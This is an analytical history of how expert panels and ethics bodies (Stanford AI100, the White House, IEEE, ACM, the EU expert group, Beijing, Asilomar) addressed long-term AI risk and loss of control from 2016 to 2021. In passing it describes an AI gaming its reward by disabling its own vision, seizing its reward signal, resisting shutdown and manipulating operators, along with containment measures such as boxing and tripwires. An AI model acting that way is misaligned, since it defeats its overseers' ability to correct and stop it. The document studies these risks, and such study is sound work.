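The panel came closest to the problem of control in its discussion of law. It pointed out that AI may behave in ways its designers do not expect, while American courts generally compensate only for injuries that someone could have foreseen. A court might then blame the wrong person, or nobody, and leave the victim to bear the loss. The panel treated this unpredictability as a question of who should pay for the harm.

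The report made three recommendations. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Lawmakers should remove obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, including American computer-crime and copyright laws that might stop outsiders from examining a company's system. Public and private funders should spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society. The panel included methods for assessing safety in the last recommendation but did not mention research on controlling more capable systems.

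### Russell, Tegmark and the press

MIT Technology Review gathered the first replies on the day of release. The story is copied on the website of the company gotcha! as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, and Georgia Tech's news listing, *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), shows when and where the original appeared.

Russell, who that week had announced a new research centre on human-compatible AI at Berkeley, told the magazine he agreed that there was no imminent threat. He rejected the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing the people who raised long-term concerns. The panel had not written that there was no long-term risk, but it had spoken of fantastic predictions and scare-mongering, and had called superhuman robots probably impossible, without mentioning a serious version of the worry.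 Russell was objecting to this tone, which could lead readers to take the report as a general all-clear.

According to gotcha!'s copy of the story, Tegmark agreed with the panel about the opportunities but suggested that it had been too hasty in dismissing risks from unforeseen technological shifts. He called the claim about superhuman robots "controversial and viewed by some AI researchers as too pessimistic", meaning pessimistic about what machines would be able to do. Neither the panel nor Etzioni offered an argument for the claim in response.

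Etzioni defended the report in the same story, calling its release "a coming-of-age moment for the field" and complaining that the fearmongering was "not based on any data". The panel's own forecasts had the same weakness, because data on machines that do not yet exist are scarce. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, welcomed a more sober assessment after what he called a constant barrage from the "so-called experts of doom".

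Other outlets kept the time limit. GeekWire told readers to put away their Terminator nightmares "at least for the next 15 years". Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* also limited the reassurance in both its headline and its first lines. Both outlets took the report as an answer to the danger shown in films, which was the version the panel had chosen to discuss.

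Horvitz used the passage similarly. One of his December 2016 slides, headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", contains only the executive summary's two sentences on imminent threat and on goals. Earlier in the slides, he summarised the longer-term findings of the 2008–09 AAAI panel as "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", along with a need to study how to control the behaviour of AI systems and whether containment was relevant. The interim report he and Selman wrote in 2009 had instead described "overall skepticism", so by his later account the panel was more divided than that report suggested.

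### Grosz and Stone look back

Two years after the report's release, Grosz and Stone explained some of the decisions behind it in an article for Communications of the ACM. They conceded that the short schedule had made the panel less diverse in geography and academic field than they would have liked, as some readers had noticed. The Standing Committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities.

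They also confirmed part of what Russell had objected to. The panel "deliberately did not give much weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic", because it wanted a balanced assessment by people at the heart of the field. Leaving out extreme positions is sensible if someone has first checked that they are also wrong. The panel may have done so in its discussions, but it published no such check, so readers had to trust its judgement of what counted as excessive. Grosz and Stone quoted the philosopher James Moor's observation that people in ethical arguments usually agree on values but disagree about facts, and presented the report as a way to bring expert knowledge to the facts. Yet the panel had passed over loss of control, which is a good example of a dispute about facts.

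Their article made a better argument about general AI than the report had. They wrote that "general purpose AI", a capability that someone could add to any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction". Helping to drive a car and folding laundry make different demands on reasoning and required quite different algorithms, but people can do both, so they assume that a machine that can do one should be able to do the other. Each success in AI was therefore much weaker evidence of general ability than the public supposed.

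This is a good explanation of why people overestimated the systems of 2018. It applies to future systems only if AI methods remain domain-specific. Grosz and Stone described the methods of the time that way but did not argue that they had to stay so. A single method that learned many unrelated tasks would make that premise false.

Grosz and Stone were pleased with the report's reception. It was widely covered in the press, including by the New York Times and the BBC, and teachers used it in AI classes. Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017. Grosz and Stone also credited the report with helping to shape a series of White House workshops and the documents that followed.

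### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published its own assessment, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on 12 October, six weeks after Stanford's. The Stanford report can have had only a limited influence on the workshops, since at least one, on safety and control, took place in June. The Council cited the Stanford report as a history of the field and as one of several attempts to forecast AI's future, alongside the 2008–09 AAAI panel and the San Juan conference.

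The White House had also asked for public comments and received 161, including submissions in the names of two professional bodies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, printed excerpts from both in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and cautioned that the surrounding text added nuance.

Stephen Smith, replying for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospect of superintelligent AI as Bostrom had presented it, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead anyone to curtail research. Members do not normally vote on consultation replies, but this one went out in AAAI's name, so it is closer to an official position than Dietterich and Horvitz's article.

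However, Smith called research on safer and more robust AI urgent and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He warned that machines could already make decisions faster and on a broader scale than people could monitor, as in high-speed financial trading, and suggested that government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. He expected AI engineers to learn from other fields because loss of control of an AI system was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". Bostrom and Russell would have disputed this because a faulty autopilot, unlike the AI systems they worried about, doesn't try to prevent the pilot from switching it off.

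Sven Koenig replied for ACM's special interest group on AI. He wrote that most experts thought AI worked well only in specialised domains, and that broadly intelligent, superhuman behaviour was "decades away and might never be realized." He thought exaggerated optimism was as harmful as exaggerated pessimism, because people who overrate AI may carelessly use it where they should not.

The Council took a similar view on timing. In its covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years. The main text described a "broad chasm" between existing systems and what the Council called General AI. The Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades."

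The details fit this consensus poorly. In a footnote, the Council said expert opinion ranged from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries away. It also cited a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Someone with that view can hardly think human-level AI by 2036 is very unlikely.

The Council justified its caution with the field's record of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat human players at chess within ten years, but it took forty. But the Council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a technology is decades away, as well as confident predictions that it will arrive soon.

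The Council was more candid on policy than the Stanford panel. It described the intelligence explosion in a separate paragraph, noting that it was far from certain whether such growth was likely or even possible. It gave the feared result as "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst," but concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

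The Council's reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, which would build the capacity to handle more speculative ones, and should invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, but this should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI."

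The logic is sound if the premise is true, because nobody needs to settle a question whose answer would not change what they do. But the Council asserted the premise without arguing for it. The premise would be false if preparing for superintelligence took decades of work that dealing with present risks would not produce, which was Russell's reason for starting early. It would also be false if some ways of building powerful AI were hard to reverse. The Council partly conceded the first point when it added research on longer-term capabilities, since someone sure that the fears were baseless would have less reason to pay for that.

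The Council addressed the worry directly where it touched existing engineering. It quoted at length from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop on safety and control. One of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so disables its own vision, shows the familiar difficulty of stating a goal. The Council recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies develop a mature field of AI safety engineering, much as AAAI had asked.

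MIRI called the result "very promising", mainly because the Council had acknowledged the risk and supported long-term research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he mocked a passage in which the Council noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

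President Obama told Wired that October that General AI was still a reasonably long way off, and that if people watched for signs of it over three or five decades, a later generation would be "able to see it coming and figure it out." The Council asked researchers which milestones would show that General AI was approaching. They suggested, for example, a housecleaning robot as capable as a person, or a system that could apply what it had learned from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. The Council recommended that officials track such milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when one was likely to be reached soon. It also noted that most basic research was public at the time, but that progress would be harder to follow if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

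## Ethics codes and guidelines, 2016 to 2019: IEEE, ACM, the EU expert group and Beijing

Two months after the White House report, an IEEE committee set out the argument that Stanford's panel had passed over and told AI researchers how to respond to it. Its chapter appeared in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft guide to the ethics of autonomous systems that IEEE published on 13 December with a request for comments. Over the next two and a half years, several Chinese research institutes, ACM and an expert group appointed by the European Commission also issued guidance on AI. These groups wrote for people who build, buy or regulate AI, and had to decide how much to say about systems that did not yet exist.

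### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

IEEE's standards association formally established the Global Initiative, the programme behind the guide, in April 2016, according to IEEE (2018). Eight committees each wrote a section of the draft, including one on the safety and beneficence of AGI and "artificial superintelligence". Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led that committee, and much of the work it cited came from MIRI or from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The committee therefore had the opposite bias to AAAI's panel of 2008–09. Its chapter is good evidence of what IEEE was willing to publish for discussion, but not of what IEEE's 400,000 members thought.

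The committee organised the chapter around four issues. It began by claiming that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, meaning better at pursuing complex objectives, with more autonomy, in more domains. A system might try to seize control of its own reward signal, meet conditions unlike those of its training, or do damage while exploring. The committee also repeated the argument, which it credited to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that capable systems will tend to preserve themselves and gather resources, but noted that a system's objectives could explicitly discourage both.

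In response, IEEE's committee asked AI research teams to do five things:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Build tools that let people understand how a system reasons, well enough to be sure that it will avoid the failures above.
3. Develop secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, including ways of "boxing" them.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile or unfamiliar inputs, or when their abilities jump unexpectedly.
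5. Make systems corrigible, so that they help their operators to shut them down or modify them, or at least do not resist.

No team yet knew how to deliver the last of these.

The committee also said that adding safety to a system late in its development may be difficult. It compared AI with the brain, which natural selection produced by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping whatever worked better. Nobody designed the brain to be understood, and the committee thought that reworking one so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". It classed the usual method of training neural networks as hill climbing too. It expected real AI systems to fall somewhere between a brain and a perfectly rational, understandable machine, depending on how people built them.

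Its other example was the programming language C. The designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start, which saved memory and made code more elegant. As a result, a careless program can write past the end of the space reserved for the text, and attackers still exploit this weakness. The example supports the claim that early choices are hard to reverse, but it is less helpful as a guide to action. The designers of C had a safer alternative, whereas AI researchers in 2016 could not tell which methods would produce an easily aligned system.

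The committee concluded from these examples that, as a practical rule, a potentially dangerous system should be "safe by design", meaning that the precautions around it should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators breaks this rule even if tight restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. The committee wanted teams to use boxes, tripwires and monitors only as a backup. Dietterich's proposal to limit the resources and autonomy of machine-designed systems would count as a backup on this view, although he had offered it as the main protection.

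The third issue was oversight of the researchers, who are prone to optimism about their own work. The committee recommended review boards of impartial experts, like those in medicine and social science, which would follow a project from its start. It suggested that teams agree in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, rapidly improving itself, or failing to accept correction. The committee did not address whether a board could halt a project, which matters a good deal if one of these events occurs.

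The committee also recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is in tension with corrigibility, which the committee also asked for. To produce good outcomes under bad operators, a system must sometimes refuse their corrections, which a corrigible system would always accept. The committee did not discuss this conflict.

The fourth issue was the possible scale of the change, which the committee compared to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It hoped for unprecedented prosperity but thought a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". It recommended that researchers share safety work openly across companies and countries, and that institutions let them raise concerns about their own laboratory without fear of retribution. It was less sure about openness in other AI research, because the benefits had to be weighed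 against the risks of disclosure. It ended by asking developers to adopt Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

The committee gave no dates or probabilities, so its chapter does not contradict the Stanford panel's sentence about an imminent threat. The two groups disagreed about whether a danger with no known date warranted the seven pages of advice the committee gave.

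### The first edition, without the chapter

IEEE received more than two hundred pages of comments on the first draft. It published a second in December 2017, which kept the original eight subjects, added five more, and still had a committee on superintelligence. Inverse reported that Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the standards association, hoped consensus on human values would "overcome current sensationalism and fears", though he did not specify which fears.

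IEEE published the finished first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 without the chapter on AGI and superintelligence. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees whose chapters it was unable to include "for timing reasons". The other two chapters were about autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). IEEE added that once the chapters had completed their review and it had accepted them, they could appear in the guide or in another of its publications.

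This is the only reason IEEE gave for the omission, and it may well be true, but it doesn't explain why these chapters were late. The extended reality chapter was one of five added in 2017, so it had been in preparation for a year less than the chapters on AGI and weapons, which dated from the first draft. The other four chapters added in 2017 were ready in time.

IEEE's account of its review suggests other possibilities. Reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it agreed with IEEE's existing policy statements, and IEEE's need to stay neutral, and so credible, in areas where it might later become active. Any of these could have delayed a chapter on AGI. The two original chapters that dropped out covered the most disputed subjects in the guide, which is a reason to suspect that the reviewers rejected the committee's claims, but IEEE published nothing to show that they did.

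The chapter on AGI lost some standing as a result. Both drafts had contained only "candidate recommendations", but the governors of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the first edition and offered it to governments and businesses as guidance. The advice on privacy and well-being therefore gained some official support that the advice on AGI never had. This support was limited, because IEEE stated that the views in the guide were its authors' and did not necessarily reflect IEEE policy.

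IEEE gave little attention to long-term AI risk elsewhere in its programme. It listed 14 standards projects in the 2019 edition and credited several to committees of the Initiative, but none to the committee on AGI. The project closest to the subject was on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, supported by IEEE's Reliability Society.

The Initiative also chose terms that suit narrow systems. It avoided the "vague term 'AI'" and wrote of autonomous and intelligent systems, calling a system autonomous if it can do its tasks despite changes "within the given domain". AGI, by contrast, isn't confined to a domain. Still, the first edition includes one general principle on control, that governments and industry should identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to these systems and make rules to ensure effective human control.

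### ACM's statement and code

IEEE's weapons committee complained in 2016 that professional codes of conduct often have loopholes, because they hold members to standards but don't apply those standards to the things members make. ACM was already revising its code, which dated from 1992.

ACM's US policy council had already published a narrower text, the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, in January 2017, and ACM's European policy committee adopted it that May. The statement's seven principles cover awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, the origin of data, auditability, and validation and testing. The councils had in mind programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. One principle holds institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

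The statement doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Its remedies work only if an institution is in charge of the algorithm and an injured person can complain and get a decision changed. Those conditions are reasonable to expect in credit scoring, but not in the case that worried Bostrom, where nobody can change the decision. The councils were addressing algorithms already in use, so the omission doesn't show what they thought about later ones.

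ACM's governing council adopted the new *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* on 22 June 2018. Two of its clauses are relevant here.

Clause 2.5 of the ACM code requires "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed." The clause applies to software of any ability, so it would bind a member who built a dangerously capable system.

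The rule offers less protection against loss of control than it appears to, for two reasons. Reassessing a system in use helps only if people can still withdraw it when the results are bad. The rule also concerns deployment, whereas IEEE's committee was worried about systems still in development and wanted secure places to test them. A company could comply with the rule and still run a very capable system inside its own laboratory without considering either problem.

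Under clause 3.7 of the ACM code, people in leadership roles should take special care of systems that become part of the infrastructure of society, such as those that commerce, travel, government or healthcare depend on. Leaders must monitor how far society relies on a system and accept that their duties may grow as that reliance grows. If no suitable standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to see that someone develops them.

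Horvitz had suggested in his founding memo for the Stanford study that people might lose control of AI slowly. Clause 3.7 is the closest ACM came to addressing this possibility, because a society that cannot function without a system has already lost some of its ability to switch it off, even if the system is not intelligent. However, the clause's main example of good stewardship is fair access, and nothing in it suggests that the system might act against its owners.

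The code does not mention long-term risk under any name. A rule about it would have been hard to enforce. An ethics committee can establish that a member failed to test a program properly, but it would be much harder to discipline someone for a wrong view about superintelligence.

### The EU expert group and its disputed paragraph

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It drew on some of the same people as the professional societies, though it was not one itself. Its members included Raja Chatila, who chaired IEEE's Global Initiative, and Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, who sat on the Initiative's executive committee. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute was also a member.

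The group released a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. A section on critical concerns covered the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The section ended with a passage on potential longer-term concerns, which the members said had been "highly controversial" among them. They had not agreed on how real these concerns were and asked the public to comment on this.

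The draft passage states that all current AI is specialised and needs human experts to specify its targets. It then gives three examples of what might come later: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The members placed these in the very distant future and thought their probability might be very small, but recommended regular assessments because the harm could be very high.

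More than 500 responses to the consultation followed, and the group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The passage survived in a shorter form:

| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Admission that members disagreed | In the opening sentences | Removed |
| Probability and harm | Perhaps very small probability, possibly very high harm | No estimate of probability; "high-impact" concerns |
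| Examples | Consciousness, moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", in a footnote |
| Sceptics | Members had not agreed | "Many others" consider the examples unrealistic |
| Recommendation | Regular assessments | Regular assessments |

The final wording explains the long-term concerns less fully than the earlier version, giving examples only in a footnote. In the footnote, the group wrote that "some" take the examples seriously and "many others" find them unrealistic, but it gave no source for either claim. The group added superintelligence to the examples and kept its argument that rare events with very large effects deserve attention even when nobody can estimate their probability well. It did not say who should carry out the assessments.

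Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described some of the dispute in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel on the day the guidelines were published. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months on a list of "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. The list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

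According to Metzinger, the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines". Metzinger also objected that the group included, by his count, only four ethicists.

Metzinger's account comes from one participant, who was on the losing side. The draft shows that members disagreed about the longer-term passage, but not who took which side, and his story about industry pressure concerns the red lines in general. His charge that the group ignored long-term risks is also too strong, since the final text has a passage on them, though it has little substance. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

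The rest of the guidelines deal with control in a practical way. The first of their seven requirements is human agency and oversight, and a checklist for developers includes the question of whether a system has a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. That was the right question for the AI of 2019, but a harder one for the self-improving AGI in the draft would be whether the system would let anyone stop it. IEEE's committee had raised that question under the name of corrigibility.

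### Beijing and Asilomar

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. The last, a two-sentence principle headed "Long-term Planning", encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and calls for strategic designs to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

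Two related principles are that researchers should keep improving the "controllability" of AI systems and that countries and organisations should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". The drafters did not connect either principle with superintelligence.

TechNode (2019), an outlet that covers Chinese technology, compared the Beijing principles with those issued the same month by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found the OECD's version bland and credited Beijing with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence, but noted that the Beijing text gave no concrete steps for putting its principles into practice. "Acknowledging" is slightly too strong, because the principles refer to potential risks and call for research, which a sceptic could support in order to show that the risks were small.

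The list of supporters is more striking than the wording, because institutions endorsed a request for research on superintelligence. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles on the day of release. So did an industry alliance that involved firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The AAAI officers who signed the 2015 open letter, by contrast, did so as individuals. Endorsing the principles committed the institutions to little, however, since the principles do not require anyone to fund the research or do it.

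Western researchers had signed something much stronger two years earlier. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had met in 2009, and drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of the attendees supported. Five come under the heading of longer-term issues, and they are much more specific than anything in Beijing's text:

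- Since there is no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- Advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth and needs planning and resources to match.
- Planning and mitigation should be in proportion to the expected impact of the risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".
- AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth needs strict safety and control measures.
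- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

The last principle is close to the norm from Bostrom's book that IEEE's committee had quoted a few weeks earlier. The first principle is hard to reconcile with the Stanford panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and often criticised fears of superintelligence. His signature shows how little some of the principles require a signatory to believe. Someone who puts the expected impact of existential risk near zero can still agree that mitigation should be in proportion to it. The principle on upper limits is more demanding, because a signatory can't consistently be confident that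 AI will stop short of human ability.

The high threshold at the conference shows broad agreement among the attendees, whom the institute had invited. Because the institute is a campaigning organization, its principles are not the position of any professional body, however many AAAI or ACM members signed them. But the signatures show that in 2017 many researchers were willing to endorse language about existential risk that their own societies did not use.

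### Silence and denial

None of the four bodies claimed that superintelligence was impossible, that it would be safe, or that its danger was too remote to matter. The EU group came closest when it reported that many people found the examples unrealistic, but it attributed this view to others and still asked for regular assessments.

Omitting long-term risk from a document is weaker evidence of dismissing it than denying it would be, because an omission has many possible causes. IEEE's first edition omits the subject because a chapter missed its deadline, and forecasts don't belong in a code of ethics like ACM's. A group may also leave a subject out because its members can't agree on it, as the EU group nearly did. Someone who accepted the White House's argument that the right near-term policies were the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified could omit the subject while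 being quite worried about it.

Drafts sometimes help explain why a body left out or shortened its discussion of long-term AI risk. IEEE and the EU group both discussed AGI before cutting or shortening the passage, so neither had overlooked the subject. ACM's two texts provide no similar evidence. Its code did not include the doubts about superhuman AI that Sven Koenig had sent to the White House in 2016. Koenig also sat on the executive committee of IEEE's Global Initiative, which published its chapter on superintelligence in two drafts.

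Silence on long-term risk should not be counted as concern about it either. ACM's demand for extraordinary care with machine learning is a good rule for a future superintelligence, but ACM could have written it with only biased hiring software in mind. The table therefore lists what each text contains on AGI or superintelligence separately from the text's status.

| Body | Date | Wording on AGI or superintelligence | Status |
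|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Global Initiative, drafts | December 2016 and December 2017 | Sections on the safety of AGI and superintelligence; in 2016, advice on corrigibility, safe design and review boards | Drafts for comment, with "candidate recommendations" |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Five principles on longer-term issues, including existential risk | Issued by a campaign institute; individuals signed |
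| ACM policy committees, statement on algorithms | January and May 2017 | None | Position of two policy committees |
| ACM, Code of Ethics | June 2018 | None; "extraordinary care" with risks in machine learning | Adopted by ACM's council; applies to all members |
| EU expert group, draft | December 2018 | Self-improving AGI as a very distant concern, with an admission that members disagreed | Consultation draft |
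| IEEE Global Initiative, first edition | 2019 | No chapter, "for timing reasons" | Endorsed by the standards association's governors; not IEEE policy |
| EU expert group, final guidelines | April 2019 | "Longer-term concerns", with AGI and superintelligence in a footnote | Voluntary guidance from an independent group |
| BAAI, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* | May 2019 | Encourages continuous research on potential risks of AGI and superintelligence | Voluntary; endorsed by universities, institutes and an industry alliance |

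## The 2021 Stanford report

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100) published its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, on 16 September 2021. The new panel neither confirmed nor withdrew the 2016 verdict outright in its chapters on dangers and on general AI, but it included a sentence on losing control of AI that went further than the first panel had.

### Twelve standing questions

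The Standing Committee allowed more time to prepare this report than the first. In response to criticism of the first report, it invited researchers around the world to propose workshops. It received more than 100 proposals and funded two, neither of them about long-term risk. Both workshops took place in 2019. "Prediction in Practice" dealt with AI that predicts human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and "Coding Caring" dealt with AI that helps people look after one another.

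The committee wrote the panel's charge that summer and called it "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". The committee asked the panel to consider the whole world instead of a typical North American city. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 17-member panel, which began work in the autumn of 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. Most of the 2016 panel had been AI researchers, but Littman described his panel as "almost half social scientists and half computer science people" (Brown University, *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

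The committee wrote twelve "standing questions" that later panels could answer again, so that readers could compare editions. The first is about pictures that show progress. The others cover recent advances, open challenges, the science of human intelligence, the prospects for more general AI, public opinion, government, the roles of universities and companies, opportunities, dangers, economic effects, and whether it is worthwhile to build human ways of thinking into machines. The committee also added two questions from the workshops and asked the panel to annotate the 2016 report, which the panel did in an appendix.

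The new format required a panel to address general AI, but not long-term risk. One question asks about the prospects for general AI and another about the "most pressing" dangers of AI, and neither asks what dangers general AI would bring. The second question is also unlikely to prompt discussion of long-term risk, because a danger whose date nobody knows is hardly pressing, however large it might be.

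### Four present dangers

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel's answer to the tenth standing question ("SQ"), discusses four dangers under separate headings.

The report's discussion of dangers began with techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any social problem, though it is only a tool. Automated social services can be rigid and refuse help to migrants and others who don't fit their categories. Amazon had to discard a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned a bias against women from past data. Recommendation systems can make such biases worse, because they learn from biased users and then feed the bias back to them.

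In the week of the report's launch, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher on the panel, gave a new example. Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021) reported that Australia was about to let police in two of its largest states try out facial recognition to check that people in quarantine were at home. Walsh complained that this had happened "without any debate", despite the known risk of bias against people of colour.

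The panel called its next danger "adopting a statistical perspective on justice", mainly meaning mistaking a probability for a fact. A court may treat an algorithm's estimate that a defendant will reoffend as a near certainty, although the designers of such tools warned against this. A 2016 study of one American city found that PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, disproportionately flagged areas with more non-white and low-income residents. An audit of a tool for screening job applicants found that its two strongest predictors of success were being named Jared and playing high school lacrosse. The panel added that people who know neither the data nor the algorithm have little chance of bringing a legal claim.

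The panel warned that disinformation, through fake videos and bots that simulate public agreement, could make AI "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". This was the panel's strongest language, but it had the least evidence behind it because this part of the chapter described no particular case.

The fourth danger was discrimination and error in medicine. Companies tend to build one system, for example to predict which patients will deteriorate, and sell it to many hospitals. Even a difference in how doctors order tests can make its predictions less accurate, and its accuracy often declines as practices change. Staff then alternate between ignoring the system and trusting it when it is wrong. Optum, a health-services company, had an algorithm for choosing patients who might benefit from extra care. Its designers left out race but included each patient's expected cost to the health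 system. Care for Black patients costs an average of $1,800 less per year than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

Optum's designers wanted to measure medical need and specified cost instead. This is the same kind of mistake as telling a robot vacuum cleaner to maximise the dirt it collects. The panel rightly treated the case as racial discrimination, but it is also a real example of how hard it is to state a goal. In its chapter on open challenges, the panel cited a result from economics that describes the general problem: people rewarded only for the measurable part of a job neglect the rest. The Optum case does not illustrate the other half of Bostrom's argument, because the algorithm did not resist correction once people discovered the fault.

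### What the panel wrote about control

The panel raised the long-term worry in the introduction to the dangers chapter, writing that as AI systems become more capable and society builds them into its infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning." It then mentioned new research on making AI systems "less reliant on explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives."

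In a footnote to the first sentence, the panel cited *The Alignment Problem*, a 2020 book by Brian Christian about the difficulty of making machine learning reflect human values. For the second, it cited a progress report from the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell had announced in the week of the 2016 report. Russell had objected to that earlier report.

The panel accepted that the concern grows as AI becomes more capable, which the 2016 panel had not done. It committed itself to little else, because "more concerning" could mean a rise from negligible to slight. The sentence is also about the consequences of losing control, not the probability. The reference to infrastructure suggests a gradual loss of control through dependence, one of the two routes Horvitz had allowed for in his founding memo. The panel did not describe a system that resists its operators.

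The chapter moves on immediately to machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", and then to the "many other important and subtler dangers at present" that fill the rest of it. The summary at the front of the report repeats the chapter's opening sentence and then skips to techno-solutionism. Anyone who read only the summaries would not learn that the panel had mentioned control.

The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in that chapter, the conclusions, or the chapters on general AI, open challenges, public sentiment and government. The panel used "superhuman", but to describe scores on question-answering tests and a proposed team of robot footballers.

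The report's chapter on government discussed a related subject, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Military uses had been outside the scope of the 2016 report. The panel reported researchers' fears that such weapons could threaten international stability, and the arguments of the United States, Russia and NATO countries that existing law already covered them. Bostrom was worried about people losing control against their wishes, whereas an army that deploys such weapons gives up some control on purpose.

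The other subject was alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The panel called this, together with getting machines to cooperate smoothly with people, "perhaps the most inspiring challenge" in the field. It thought it naive to expect that anyone could define a core set of universal values and build them directly into a machine, because even a norm as basic as the one against killing varies between societies. Capable systems would therefore have to learn the norms around them and adapt as these changed, and independent reviewers would have to be able to check their decisions. The 2021 panel described the problem of setting goals more carefully than the first panel had, but it presented alignment as an aspiration for researchers and did not discuss what might happen if they failed.

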